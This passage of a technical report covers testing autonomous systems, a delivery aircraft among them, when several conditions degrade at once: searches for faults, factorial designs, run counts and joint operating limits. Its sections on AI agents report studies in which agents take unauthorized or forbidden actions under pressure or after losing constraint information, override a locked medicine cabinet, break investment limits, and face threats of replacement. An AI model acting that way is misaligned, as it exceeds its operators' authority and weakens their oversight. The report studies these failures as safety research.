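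*LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) gives a smaller example from cars, in which a language model generated the fault tests. One test combined a delay in the engine speed sensor with an accelerator pedal sensor stuck at one value, and the simulated car went from safe to faulty behaviour. But a delay in the pedal sensor alone had already caused unacceptable changes in engine speed, so the test does not show that two faults are needed to cause a problem.

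An engineer can check whether a failure requires a combination of faults by removing one fault at a time, as with test 9 in the nine-test array, and repeating each run if the outcome varies.

### Using a cheap system to choose tests for an expensive one

Some failures in a simulator do not occur on the real system, and some real failures do not occur in the simulator. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use a cheap system, usually a simulator, to decide which tests to run on an expensive target system. Their procedure has five steps:

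1. Run a few tests on the target and train a model to predict how badly it will fail in other scenarios.
2. Shortlist untested scenarios that differ from those already tested.
3. Use results from the cheap system to correct the model's predictions for the shortlist.
4. Group the scenarios that are likely to fail, and test one from each group on the target.
5. Retrain the model and repeat until the test budget runs out.

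The correction in step 3 compares n scenarios that have both a prediction and a cheap result with k others nearby that have only a cheap result:

**Corrected estimate = average prediction + β × (average cheap result for the k − average cheap result for the n)**

Suppose the average prediction is 0.50, on a scale where higher is worse. The low-compute system averages 0.60 on the same scenarios and 0.70 on the others, which suggests that the first group was slightly too easy. With β = 0.5, the corrected estimate is 0.55. β depends on how closely the predictions and the low-compute system's results vary together, and it falls to zero if they are unrelated. The correction makes the estimate steadier but does not remove any bias in the model.

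Parashar and colleagues tried the procedure on a driving planner, a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a system that detects vehicles in camera images. They report up to twice as many failures as other methods found with the same number of target tests. The results for the four-legged robot, with 30 tests, were more modest. About 60% of the tests revealed a failure, compared with 50% for another method. But 20% revealed a severe failure, compared with none for the other method. They repeated this experiment only twice.

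The simulator was more useful when its results correlated more closely with the target's in cases where failures occurred. For the driving planner, this correlation was only about 0.15, and the simulator's results added little. For vehicle detection, it was about 0.5, and using the simulator's results raised the share of tests that found a failure from 14% to 24%. None of the four tasks involved a lost communications link, so an operator of the delivery aircraft would have to measure the correlation with the link degraded.

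Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, through the same 2,700 starting encounters and searched for sequences in which only one system failed. They found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X, arising from 10 of the starting encounters, and 39 that occurred only with TCAS, arising from 22. The operator of the delivery aircraft could compare old and new software in the same way to find combinations that an update has made more dangerous.

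### What a search can miss

**A search that finds nothing does not show that the system is safe.** In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the program had missed one. Formal verification can prove that a failure cannot occur, but usually only in a simplified model. A tester can at least check the search by planting a known fault and counting how many runs the search takes to find it. For example, the planted fault could make the software ignore the return command when the link drops during a turn.

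A search can also find the same failure many times. Li and colleagues describe a tool whose 330 scenarios included 52 accidents, but only four of these were distinct. The rest differed only in objects that should not have affected the vehicle. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that adaptive stress testing tends to repeat the same types of failure and to pick crashes that no vehicle could avoid. Adding knowledge about driving to the score produced a wider range of failures.

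Making tests more varied can reduce the number of failures found. When Parashar and colleagues removed both steps that spread out their vehicle-detection tests, the share of tests that found a failure rose from 24% to 32%, but the failures were much more alike. Engineers who want to fix faults should therefore judge a search by how many distinct failures it finds.

The simulator may also be wrong about degraded conditions, even if it is accurate in normal flight. In the ACAS X simulations, the sensors had no noise and the pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the search could not find failures caused by a bad sensor or a pilot who ignored an alert. For the delivery aircraft, a simulator that drops a tenth of messages at random would poorly model a link that goes silent for ten seconds behind a building. Engineers can degrade the link on purpose during test flights, record the gaps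 between messages and play them back in the simulator. They should do the same with two conditions degraded together, because a storm may affect the link and the sensors in ways that separate recordings would miss.

A system that has been fixed to handle the worst sequence may still fail milder ones. In the autopilot tests described earlier, Li and colleagues found that all four autopilots built entirely from AI sometimes failed an easier case despite passing a harder one. This happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of test cases for the affected manoeuvres. One of the four conventionally structured autopilots had the same problem. Some autopilots also passed a test but failed it when the researchers rotated the whole scene on the map. After a fix, engineers should therefore rerun the sequence with each disturbance, one at a time, made earlier, later, weaker or absent, which gives 12 extra sequences for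 three disturbances.

### Confirming failures on hardware

The easiest way to check a simulated failure is to repeat it in a more detailed simulator. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025) searches for failures in a simplified drone simulator that runs about ten times as fast as the full one, then repeats the predicted failures in the full version. This removes false alarms but cannot recover failures that the simplified version missed, so a tester should also run, in the full simulator, a random sample of the sequences that looked safe.

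The next step is hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which the real flight controller runs while a computer simulates the aircraft and its surroundings. This shows whether a timing problem still occurs on the real processor, without putting an aircraft at risk. *RflyUT-Sim* (2025) describes a platform that connects real controllers to simulated drone traffic and can add severe weather, flying obstacles and malfunctions.

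Chambers and colleagues took the last step with a six-rotor drone, using the same software versions as in the simulation and changing only the coordinates of the flight. They flight-tested six of the eight faults. They tested the other two only in simulation, the GPS fault because they could not control the satellite signals and the autopilot fault because a flight test could have caused a crash.

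If a failure occurs in flight only when the link drops within a certain second, a person at a switch will often miss it, so software should detect the right state and cut the link. One flight without the failure proves little. A failure that occurs in 65% of attempts has about a 4% chance of not appearing in three flights, but for one that occurs in 12%, it takes 24 flights to bring that chance below 5%. If the failure still does not appear, engineers should compare the flight log with the simulated run to check that the conditions matched before they call it a false alarm.

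### When to stop searching

Lee and colleagues stopped most of their searches after a fixed number of runs, and Parashar and colleagues stop when the test budget runs out. Both rules are practical, but neither indicates how many failures remain.

The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, gives a rough idea of what share of further failures would be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds of failure that have appeared only once by the total number of failures. If 60 failures fall into eight kinds and three of those kinds appeared once, about 3 / 60 = 5% of further failures would be of a new kind. The rule assumes independent samples, but an adaptive search keeps returning to failures it has already found, so it is safer to run many separate searches from different starting states and count one failure from each.

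The tester should choose the stopping rule in advance, such as stopping once the estimate is below 5% and the search has found every planted fault. Each software change or added disturbance restarts the count, because the earlier searches covered a different system or different conditions.

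## Measuring whether conditions interact

A search may show that the delivery aircraft fails when it loses its link with only seconds to decide, but not how much each condition contributes. To measure that, the tester runs a factorial experiment, which means choosing levels for each condition, running every combination of those levels many times, and comparing the failure rates.

### How a factorial experiment separates the effects

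With two conditions at two levels each, the experiment has four sets of runs, or cells. If the aircraft fails at the rates assumed earlier, the results are:

| | Minutes to decide | Seconds to decide | Effect of the short deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link full | 0.1% | 2% | +1.9 points |
| Link lost | 1% | 12% | +11 points |
| Effect of losing the link | +0.9 points | +10 points | |

Losing the link adds 0.9 percentage points to the failure rate when the aircraft has minutes to decide, and 10 points when it has seconds. The average of these increases, 5.45 points, is the main effect of losing the link. Their difference, 9.1 points, is the interaction, which equals the excess over the sum prediction, p11 − p10 − p01 + p00. The deadline column gives the same figure, 11 − 1.9 = 9.1.

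A main effect can mislead when the interaction is large. The average effect of losing the link, 5.45 points, is six times the true effect when there are minutes to decide and just over half the true effect when there are only seconds. The tester should therefore publish the rate in every cell as well as the averages.

Testing all four combinations of link state and deadline lets the tester use every run to estimate every effect. With 100 runs of each combination, the tester compares 200 runs with the link lost against 200 with it full, then uses the same 400 runs to compare the two deadlines. Changing one condition at a time would spread the 400 runs over three combinations, leaving about 133 on each side of a comparison, and would never test both changes together. The nine-test covering array cannot measure interactions either, because it tests each pair of link and information levels with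 only one deadline and one navigation level.

The tester should run the cells in random order, so that a change in the weather does not affect one cell more than the others. In a simulator, using the same encounters in all four cells also helps, because differences in their difficulty then largely cancel out.

### How many runs an interaction needs

The standard error of an estimate is the typical amount by which it would vary if the tester repeated the whole experiment. Suppose each of the four cells has *n* runs and the results vary equally in all of them, with variance σ² for a single run. The main effect multiplies each cell's failure rate by +½ or −½, and the interaction multiplies it by +1 or −1. Variances grow with the square of these numbers:

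**Variance of a main effect = 4 × (½)² × σ²/n = σ²/n**

**Variance of the interaction = 4 × 1² × σ²/n = 4σ²/n**

The standard error is the square root of the variance, so the interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the main effect therefore takes four times as many runs, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. Some textbooks define the interaction as half the difference, which gives it the same standard error as a main effect. This doesn't reduce the number of runs needed, because it also halves the quantity the tester is trying to detect.

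With three conditions, there is also a three-way interaction, which is the change in a two-way interaction when the third condition gets worse. Its standard error is four times that of a main effect. The table assumes three conditions at two levels each and a failure rate near 50%, where results vary most.

| Effect | Total runs for a 95% interval of ±5 points |
|---|---|
| Main effect | About 1,540 |
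| Two-way interaction | About 6,150 |
| Three-way interaction | About 24,600 |

Results vary less when failures are rare, but interactions are usually smaller too. In the delivery aircraft example, about 130 runs in each cell would give an 80% chance of detecting the 9.1-point interaction at the usual 5% significance level. If the aircraft failed in 5% rather than 12% of encounters where both conditions were bad, the interaction would be 2.1 points, and the same test would need about 1,390 runs in each cell.

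Giving each cell the same number of runs makes the analysis simple but is not always efficient. In the example, 78% of the variance of the interaction estimate comes from the cell where both conditions are bad. If the tester put 55% of the runs in that cell and 5% in the baseline, about 340 runs would estimate the interaction as precisely as 520 runs split equally. However, the baseline would then have fewer than 20 runs, which is far too few for a comparison with the product rule.

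Repeated runs are also less informative than they look if they all use the same few scenarios. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety test for AI agents that do office work, therefore keeps all runs of related tasks together when it estimates uncertainty. It tests instructions that do and do not state a required check, each at two levels of what it calls distance. The researchers fixed the analysis plan before they saw the results. Across six models, the interaction was −2.0 points of safety, with an interval from −4.9 to +0.9. This does not show an interaction, but it makes a penalty of more than about 5 points unlikely, which readers could not learn from a report of only "no significant interaction".

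Measuring several outcomes also raises the chance of finding an interaction where none exists. With no real interactions, four independent outcomes would give at least one result below the 5% threshold about 19% of the time. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) crosses three ways of organising a group of AI agents with two alignment settings, and reports a significant interaction for one of four outcomes. The reported p-value of 0.002 would still be significant if the threshold were four times as strict.

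### How many runs a claim of no failures needs

An assessor may care less about the interaction than about whether each combination of conditions is safe enough. Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of no failures in 299 independent runs would be 0.99^299, just under 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 299 such runs can therefore claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. This is the minimum number of runs, because with 298 the chance would be slightly above 5%.

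This claim covers only the mixture of conditions in the runs. The delivery aircraft has 27 combinations of link, information and time to decide, so 299 runs spread evenly would put about 11 in each. If no run failed, the results would support an average failure rate below 1%, but one combination could still fail up to 27% of the time if the others never failed. Making the claim for each combination separately takes 27 × 299 = 8,073 runs.

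The 8,073 runs do not give 95% confidence in all 27 claims at once. If every combination failed exactly 1% of the time, there would be a 75% chance that at least one would have no failures in its 299 runs. To bring that chance below 5%, the tester needs 624 runs for each combination, or 16,848 in total.

An aircraft that fails in 0.1% of encounters, a tenth of the limit, can also miss the target, because it has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. Across 8,073 runs, it would fail about eight times on average. The tester could instead allow one failure in 473 runs, which supports the same claim, but has to choose that rule before starting, because adding runs after a failure until the numbers look acceptable would weaken the claim.

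### An experiment that crossed three conditions

Software agents are cheap enough to run thousands of times, so some of the clearest factorial data come from them. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, a September preprint from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, tested AI agents in a simulated environment called FORGE-BENCH. They asked when an agent doing a legitimate task takes an action that its operator has not authorized. They varied three conditions:

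- **Urgency.** The instructions mention a pressure such as an approaching release or limited storage. They do not change what the agent may do.
- **Missing constraint information.** Partway through the task, a summary replaces the agent's full history. It keeps the goal and the progress so far but leaves out the prohibitions.
- **An available unauthorized action.** The agent gains access to a tool that would let it break the rules. A permitted way to finish or stop safely remains open.

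In one task, the operator asks the agent to plan how to restore an earlier version of some software, but not to carry out the plan. If a preliminary check fails, which it always does, the agent should wait for the person in charge of the release. One model changed the live system when its summary left out the instruction not to carry out the plan, but reported the problem and asked for permission when the summary included it.

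The experiment tested all eight combinations of the three conditions in six domains, such as email and software release, with five models. It ran each setup five times, for a total of 1,200 runs, or 150 per combination of conditions. A run counts as a failure only if an automatic check finds that an unauthorized action changed the simulated environment. A language model that did not see the check's verdicts agreed with 94.5% of them.

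| Constraint information | Unauthorized action available | Failures without urgency | Failures with urgency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Intact | Yes | 8.7% | 10.0% | 9.33% |
| Missing | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Missing | Yes | 49.3% | 60.7% | 55.00% |

The 8.7% and 10.0% were calculated by subtraction from the totals Ying and colleagues report. The interaction between missing information and an available action is 55.00 − 9.33 − 0 + 0, or 45.7 points. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 39 to 52 points.

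Failure rates differed greatly between domains, so the runs were not fully independent. Each domain had 100 runs per level of opportunity. When the action was available, failures occurred in 78 of the 100 runs in which agents tried to recover a missing file, but in only 4 of the 100 in which they tried to improve an evaluation score. The uncertainty about a new domain is therefore much wider than the interval.

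### How much of the interaction the design builds in

Two of the four overall rates in the table had to be zero because no unauthorized action was available in those conditions. The interaction therefore equals 55.00 − 9.33, which is the effect of missing information when the action is available.

Any condition that raises the failure rate when the action is available would appear to interact with availability in the same way. Urgency, for example, raises the rate from 29.0% to 35.3% when the action is available and cannot raise it otherwise, which gives an "interaction" of 6.3 points. A tester could get a similar result for the delivery aircraft by trying a short deadline with and without an obstacle. The aircraft can pass too close to an obstacle only when there is one, so the deadline's whole effect would count as interaction.

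Availability also differs from a lost link or a stale map because it gives the agent an opportunity to fail rather than making the task harder. The useful result is the rise from 9.33% to 55.00%, nearly a factor of six. It shows that information about the constraints was an effective safeguard for these agents and usually contained the risk of having a dangerous tool available.

The researchers also recorded whether an agent skipped a required check, confirmation or wait. This broader outcome would allow a fairer test because an agent can skip these steps even when no unauthorized action is available. Agents skipped at least one in 30.6% of the 1,200 runs, compared with 16.1% for unauthorized effects. The researchers report only the overall rate, but the rate in each cell would show whether missing information and the availability of an unauthorized action together affect agents' behaviour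 or only its consequences.

The missing information also differs from the kind in the aircraft example. The agents had accurate information about the task and its surroundings, but no longer had information about the limits of their authority. The equivalent for the aircraft would be losing the rule against flying over a school, rather than losing sight of another aircraft. An aircraft may detect that its traffic data are old, but an agent without a rule has no reason to ask about it. The results therefore do not show how agents behave when their information about the outside world is incomplete.

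### What urgency added

Urgency raised the failure rate by 3.2 percentage points on average. In the worst cell, with constraints missing and the action available, it raised the rate by 11.4 points, from 49.3% to 60.7%.

| Model | Worst cell without urgency | Worst cell with urgency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 36.7% | 63.3% | +26.6 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50.0% | 66.7% | +16.7 points |
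| Hy4 preview | 40.0% | 50.0% | +10.0 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 33.3% | 43.3% | +10.0 points |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 86.7% | 80.0% | −6.7 points |

Each percentage comes from 30 runs. MiniMax's failures fell from 26 to 24, which could easily be chance, so the drop is not good evidence that urgency made the model safer.

Ying and colleagues conclude that urgency amplifies existing vulnerability. The rates are consistent with this, but 1,200 runs are too few to confirm it. With the action available, urgency added 1.3 points when the constraints were intact and 11.3 when they were missing. The interaction between urgency and missing information is therefore 10 points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 23 even if all runs were independent.

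Urgency also existed only in the wording. The agents had the same number of turns in both conditions and no actual deadline, so they always had time to check or ask. A real deadline could have a larger effect, because it can leave no time for these fallbacks as well as encourage haste.

### Restoring the missing information

In ten further domains, Ying and colleagues kept the urgency and the available action the same and varied only the constraint information. When constraints were missing, 62% of 250 runs ended in an unauthorized effect, compared with none of 250 when the original constraints were restored. The missing constraints therefore caused these failures, but the comparison does not measure an interaction because only one condition changed.

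Zero failures in 250 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 1.2% at 95% confidence. Restoring the constraints was also less effective in the first six domains, where agents with full constraint information still broke the rules in 10% of runs when the task was urgent and an action was available. A complete list of rules may therefore not be enough in every domain.

The researchers also tested whether the summary itself was harmful. In four of the domains, there were no failures in 100 runs when the summary kept the constraints, the same as with the full history, but the failure rate was 87% when the summary left them out. They chose domains that already had high failure rates, so 87% is not typical. The contrast still gives engineers a specific fix, which is to keep prohibitions and approval requirements in every summary.

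The researchers deliberately removed such constraints in every run of the missing-information condition, so the results don't show how often ordinary summaries lose them. The 55% and 62% are failure probabilities once the combination is present. To estimate total risk, an operator would also need to know how often the combination occurs.

### Experiments that raise several pressures together

Other experiments apply more kinds of pressure but separate them less clearly. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 models would use a forbidden tool to finish a task. The forbidden tools only simulated dangerous capabilities, in fields such as cybersecurity. Each scenario offered a safe tool that supposedly did the same job, but it always returned an error. The agent then received up to 12 messages of increasing pressure.

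Each run used only one of six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent's continued operation, offers of more power, or hints that nobody was watching. On average, models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure and in 46.9% by the end. The averages for the six kinds were close, from 42.8% for offers of power to 49.0% for money, with time at 46.4% and scarce resources at 48.2%.

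Of the categories Sehwag and colleagues use, scarce resources comes closest to combining a poor link with bad information. Its messages describe falling communication bandwidth and increasingly unreliable data, along with less computing power, less memory and costlier tools. All five get worse together, so the results cannot show what any one of them adds. Deadlines belong to the time category, which Sehwag and colleagues never combine with scarce resources.

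Pressure is also not the only factor in the rise from 18.6% to 46.9%. An agent has up to 12 turns before the first message and up to 156 by the end, and the safe tool keeps failing throughout. The score counts any use of the forbidden tool up to that point, so it cannot fall. A control group that received 12 neutral messages would show how much of the increase comes from repeated failure and extra chances. Many agents used the forbidden tool immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages had some effect, but a neutral message might also have prompted another attempt.

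Sehwag and colleagues crossed pressure with the name of the forbidden tool, which was either alarming or harmless. Their figures imply that the interaction differs greatly between models, which an average over the models would hide. For OpenAI's o4-mini, pressure added about 8 points with an alarming name and about 26 with a harmless one. For GPT-4o, it added a little over 40 points with either name.

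Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, compared low and high pressure in travel planning, web tasks, tool use and medical scenarios. High pressure combined urgent language with situations in which obeying the rules could make the goal impossible. GPT-4o satisfied 71.1% of safety constraints under low pressure and 54.5% under high pressure, while its rate of achieving the goal rose from 60.9% to 69.0%. An earlier part of the study tested longer tasks and unreliable tools separately, and each reduced compliance. Neither part includes all four conditions needed to measure how one pressure changes the effect of another: neither pressure, each pressure alone, and both together.

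They also tested a safeguard that removes urgent language and error messages before they reach the planning model. It reduced the fall in compliance under high pressure from 22.4 to 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 16.6 to 14.6 points for GPT-4o. Because they ran each model with and without the safeguard at both pressure levels, this part is a factorial comparison, though it crosses the safeguard with a bundle of pressures rather than one pressure with another.

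One of their medical cases resembles the combination this report covers. A user at a remote outpost reports that the doctor is unconscious, a blizzard rules out rescue for 48 hours and a colleague is close to death. The agent first refuses to open a locked medicine cabinet, then overrides the lock. They compare this with a calmer case in which a parent asks for antibiotics for a child with a fever. The two cases differ in almost every way, so the comparison illustrates a change in behaviour but doesn't show whether isolation, urgency or the illness caused it.

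Tests often bundle several changes because this makes the pressure realistic. *EAIR* (2026), a test of groups of AI agents in company roles, compares mild and strong pressure to meet performance targets. The strong version changes the instructions, the consequences shown on a dashboard and the warnings from managers together. Average compensation payments were $62.83 under mild pressure and $71.96 under strong pressure, against a limit of $40. A company could use this result to compare the two working environments, but not to decide which of the three changes to reverse first.

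### Controls that separate pressure from its setting

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) kept the decision and the rule the same and varied only the source of pressure: a performance target, a user who asked the agent to break the rule, or another person in the scenario who pushed it to do so. Each case used only one source, so the 828 cases show the effect of each source but not of two together.

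In matched cases, none of the eight models made an investment above a permitted limit when a user asked for it. When given only a target for returns, two models broke the same limit in more than 90% of the cases in which they acted. An average across the two conditions would have hidden this difference, and testing only the direct request would have missed the violations.

Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods while the target became harder, with matched runs in which the target stayed the same. Some agents that complied at first began to break rules as the target rose. The fixed-target runs, a control that PropensityBench lacks, separate the effect of rising pressure from the effect of time.

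Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, from June 2025, examines goal conflict and the threat of replacement, which are motives for an agent to act against its operator. Neither motive limits the agent's communications link, its information about the world or its time to decide, so the study cannot fill the gap left by the others, regardless of how it combined the two. Ying and colleagues contrast such studies with their own, in which the agent's task stays in line with the operator's wishes.

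### Whether any experiment crosses all three constraints

None of these experiments crosses link loss, incomplete information and time pressure. Two experiments with people come closer to testing communications loss. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024), teams worked with two robots under full or interrupted communications. Interruptions raised the average time from 6 minutes 15 seconds to 8 minutes 28 seconds and more than doubled the number of messages, but did not significantly change the number of tasks completed with the robots. Under a short deadline, the extra two minutes might have caused teams to fail tasks.

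*On-Orbit Operations Simulator for Workload Measurement during Telerobotic Training* (2020) describes ten people operating a simulated International Space Station robotic arm under conditions that included time pressure alone and time pressure with a half-second control delay. They grasped and docked objects faster under time pressure. A half-second delay is much milder than a lost link, and faster work is not necessarily safer.

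| Experiment | Communication | Information | Time | How the conditions varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Not varied | Constraints missing | Urgent wording | Crossed, along with the available action |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Messages describe less bandwidth | Messages describe unreliable data | Messages describe deadlines | First two together; deadlines in separate runs |
| Jiang and Tang | Not varied separately | Unreliable tools | Urgent wording | Bundled, or in separate variants |
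| *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* | Full or interrupted | Not varied | Not varied | One condition |
| *On-Orbit Operations Simulator for Workload Measurement during Telerobotic Training* | Half-second delay | Not varied | Time pressure | Includes a combined condition |

Some newer tests of AI models create time pressure with a clock instead of urgent wording. *Late but Valuable* (2026) describes one, Gaia2, in which models did worse on time-sensitive tasks when they spent more effort on reasoning. Another, Real-Time Reasoning Gym, moves a game forward at a fixed rate and uses a fallback action if the model misses its deadline. A tester could add a lost communications link and stale information to such an environment.

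The smallest version of the experiment for the delivery aircraft would have eight cells, covering every combination of three conditions: the supervisor answers or cannot be reached, the traffic information is current or stale, and the aircraft has minutes or seconds to decide. Both failure and at least one safe manoeuvre must be possible in every cell, or the design will partly determine the result. The tester should also record whether the aircraft asks for help and whether an answer arrives in time, to identify which fallback failed.

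The results would also test the earlier model of safeguards. The model predicts that a lost link combined with stale information causes more failures than the sum of their separate effects. It predicts the same for a lost link combined with a short deadline only if the deadline also worsens the aircraft's own decisions.

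## Deciding which combinations the system may operate in

Suppose an operator allows the delivery aircraft to fly with its link lost for up to 60 seconds, and with traffic information up to 30 seconds old. Each limit may be sound by itself, but together they let an aircraft that lost its link 59 seconds ago rely on information that is 29 seconds old. A joint limit prevents this by making the limit for one condition depend on the others.

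### From separate limits to a joint limit

Suppose the last report places another aircraft 2,100 metres from the delivery aircraft's present position, and the safe distance is 200 metres. In the worst case, the other aircraft has flown straight towards the delivery aircraft since the report, and the two keep converging until the delivery aircraft responds. It stays far enough away only if:

**Other aircraft's speed × age of information + closing speed × time to respond ≤ reported distance − safe distance**

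This example assumes that the other aircraft flies at 40 metres per second and the delivery aircraft at 20, so they approach each other at 60. The delivery aircraft takes 5 seconds to respond if it decides alone, 25 if it asks its supervisor over a full link, and 45 if it asks over an intermittent one. The table gives the maximum age of the information the delivery aircraft may use.

| Reported distance | Decides alone | Asks over a full link | Asks over an intermittent link |
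|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 m | 40 seconds | 10 seconds | Not allowed |
| 4,100 m | 90 seconds | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |

A single limit of 30 seconds would be too loose in two of these six cases and stricter than necessary in three. The limits also depend on navigation accuracy. If the aircraft could be wrong about its position by up to 400 metres, the limits in the first row would fall to 30 seconds for deciding alone and to zero for asking over a full link.

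### A joint limit drawn from simulation

In *Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification*, Costello and Xu derived a joint limit for an uncrewed surveillance aircraft. The aircraft must withdraw when a hostile aircraft comes within 20 nautical miles and abandon its mission when it comes within 10. It tracks the other aircraft by combining a radar with an infrared sensor. Costello and Xu simulated all 729 combinations of errors in each sensor's horizontal angle, vertical angle and range, using three levels for each error.

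Drawing on the opinion of four senior naval officers, the researchers judged that the aircraft could make these decisions alone if it placed the other aircraft within 800 metres of its true position at 20 miles, and within 400 metres at 10 miles. They then fitted an equation to the results and added a 10% margin, which produced one inequality for each decision. Each inequality contains all six sensor errors.

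Suppose every error has a standard deviation of 5 degrees or 5 nautical miles. The inequality for 20 miles allows any one of the four angular errors to rise to 7 degrees, but not two at once. Separate limits of 7 degrees would allow all four to rise together. The equation only adds the effects of the errors, so a joint limit can be necessary even when conditions do not interact.

Costello and Xu checked their equations on 25 further combinations. When applied to those results, the 20-mile inequality is correct in all 25 cases about whether the aircraft may decide alone. The 10-mile inequality never allows the aircraft to decide alone when the tracking error is too large, but it also rules this out in seven of the 15 cases in which the error is acceptable.

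Oddly, the inequalities also make permission easier to get when the error in the radar's range is larger. An assessor should investigate any limit that loosens as a sensor gets worse. In this case, the effect may be an artefact of the simulation, which used the same random draws in every run. Costello and Xu suggest repeating the runs with different draws.

### A permission table for the delivery aircraft

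Suppose the operator accepts a failure probability per encounter of up to 0.5% in ordinary flight and up to 5% for a few minutes under restrictions. On an open route, encounters leave minutes to decide, and on a tight route they leave only seconds. The table uses failure rates from the earlier examples and assumes that satellite navigation works.

| Link | Information | Before take-off | In flight, open route | In flight, tight route |
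|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Complete | Launch | Continue (0.1%) | Continue with restrictions (2%) |
| Lost | Complete | Do not launch | Continue with restrictions (1%) | Use the fallback (12%) |
| Full | Stale | Do not launch | Use the fallback (10%) | Use the fallback (untested) |
| Lost | Stale | Do not launch | Use the fallback (100%) | Use the fallback (untested) |

The rules are stricter before take-off because an aircraft can usually wait on the ground at little risk. In the two untested states, the system uses the fallback until tests support a better option.

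Restrictions could include a lower speed, a greater distance from traffic and a ban on flying over crowds. Each needs evidence that it works. In the earlier example, slowing the aircraft from 20 to 10 metres per second would raise the permitted age of information from 10 to about 16 seconds when the aircraft queries its supervisor over a full link.

Operating without a link also needs a time limit. If traffic updates stop when the link is lost, the aircraft has to start its fallback while the traffic information it already has is still reliable.

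Restoring the aircraft's permission to continue should take longer than withdrawing it. Otherwise, an intermittent link could make the aircraft switch repeatedly between continuing and returning. The operator could require a minute of steady messages before the aircraft resumes normal flight.

### Designing a fallback for the combined state

If the link is lost while information is stale, the fallback must work without the link or current traffic reports. For example, the aircraft could climb to an altitude that other operators have agreed to keep clear, then fly home along a stored route.

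Gorman and Payne list five resources that a system needs to keep or regain control: time, knowledge, readiness, material and energy. They add that the time available determines whether the other four are enough. An engineer can check a proposed fallback against this list.

| Resource | What the return flight needs | How the operator provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 seconds to climb | The aircraft starts to climb before its information becomes stale |
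| Knowledge | Its own position | Satellite navigation, with inertial navigation as a backup |
| Readiness | A clear altitude and a stored route | An agreement with other operators before the flight |
| Material | Working motors and a free landing pad | Pre-flight checks and a pad kept free |
| Energy | Enough to climb and fly home | The aircraft turns back before its reserve falls below this amount |

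The aircraft doesn't need to know where other traffic is if that traffic has agreed to stay away, so advance preparation makes up for the missing information here. But if jamming blocks both the communications link and satellite navigation, the aircraft may not be able to follow its stored route for long. It then needs a different fallback, such as a descent guided by a downward-facing camera.

### Recognising the state

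One degradation can hide another. For example, if the aircraft detects stale information only when a newer message arrives, it cannot do so after losing the link. Engineers can solve this by having the aircraft compare each report's time stamp with its own clock. The aircraft can also compare two separate navigation sources. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, even if the aircraft cannot identify which.

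Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that each component report when its status is degraded or unknown, instead of passing on a doubtful result as fact. A monitor would watch the main controller, which may have learned its behaviour from data, and switch to a formally verified safe controller when it detects unsafe behaviour. This is a research agenda, and the monitor would not switch controllers in an unsafe state it could not detect. The delivery aircraft's permission table should treat "unknown" as the worst level that the aircraft cannot rule out.

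Some wrong information will still look complete. With the frequencies assumed earlier, 90% of encounters have complete information and 1% have wrong information, so the information is wrong in about 1.1% of the encounters where it looks complete. If all of these end in failure when the link is lost, because nobody can correct the mistake, the failure probability on an open route is about 2.1%, roughly twice the 1% in the permission table. The operator should base permission on the higher figure. The other cells need similar corrections, though a full link may let the supervisor catch some of the mistakes.

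### Limiting simultaneous requests

If aircraft fall back on requesting help from supervisors, the operator needs to limit the size of the fleet. Suppose five supervisors each take 30 seconds to answer a request, and an aircraft can safely wait two minutes. The supervisors can answer 20 aircraft in that time. If a single storm could make every aircraft in an area request help at once, the operator should allow no more than 20 there. If the aircraft could wait only 30 seconds, the limit would be five.

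The operator can raise the limit by letting one answer serve many aircraft, much as Waymo's blackout marking reduces the number of confirmations its vehicles request. For example, a supervisor could close a whole area with one command. Routine messages could also give aircraft the current waiting time, so they do not join the queue when an answer would arrive too late.

Aircraft returning to base can end up queuing to land. If 20 return together and the base can land one a minute, the last has to hold for about 20 minutes. The operator must include that time in the energy reserve or send some aircraft to other sites.

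### What strict limits cost

An operator could avoid most combinations by allowing normal flight only when all four conditions are at their best level. If the conditions are independent and occur with the frequencies assumed earlier, this is the case in about 59% of encounters. In the other 41%, the aircraft would have to stop, return or fly under restrictions.

In Costello and Xu's scenario, the surveillance aircraft supports troops on the ground and may not return to its station once it abandons the mission. The troops lose that support needlessly if the aircraft leaves too early, and the hostile aircraft can attack it if it leaves too late. Refusing a launch can also do harm when the parcel contains urgent medicine.

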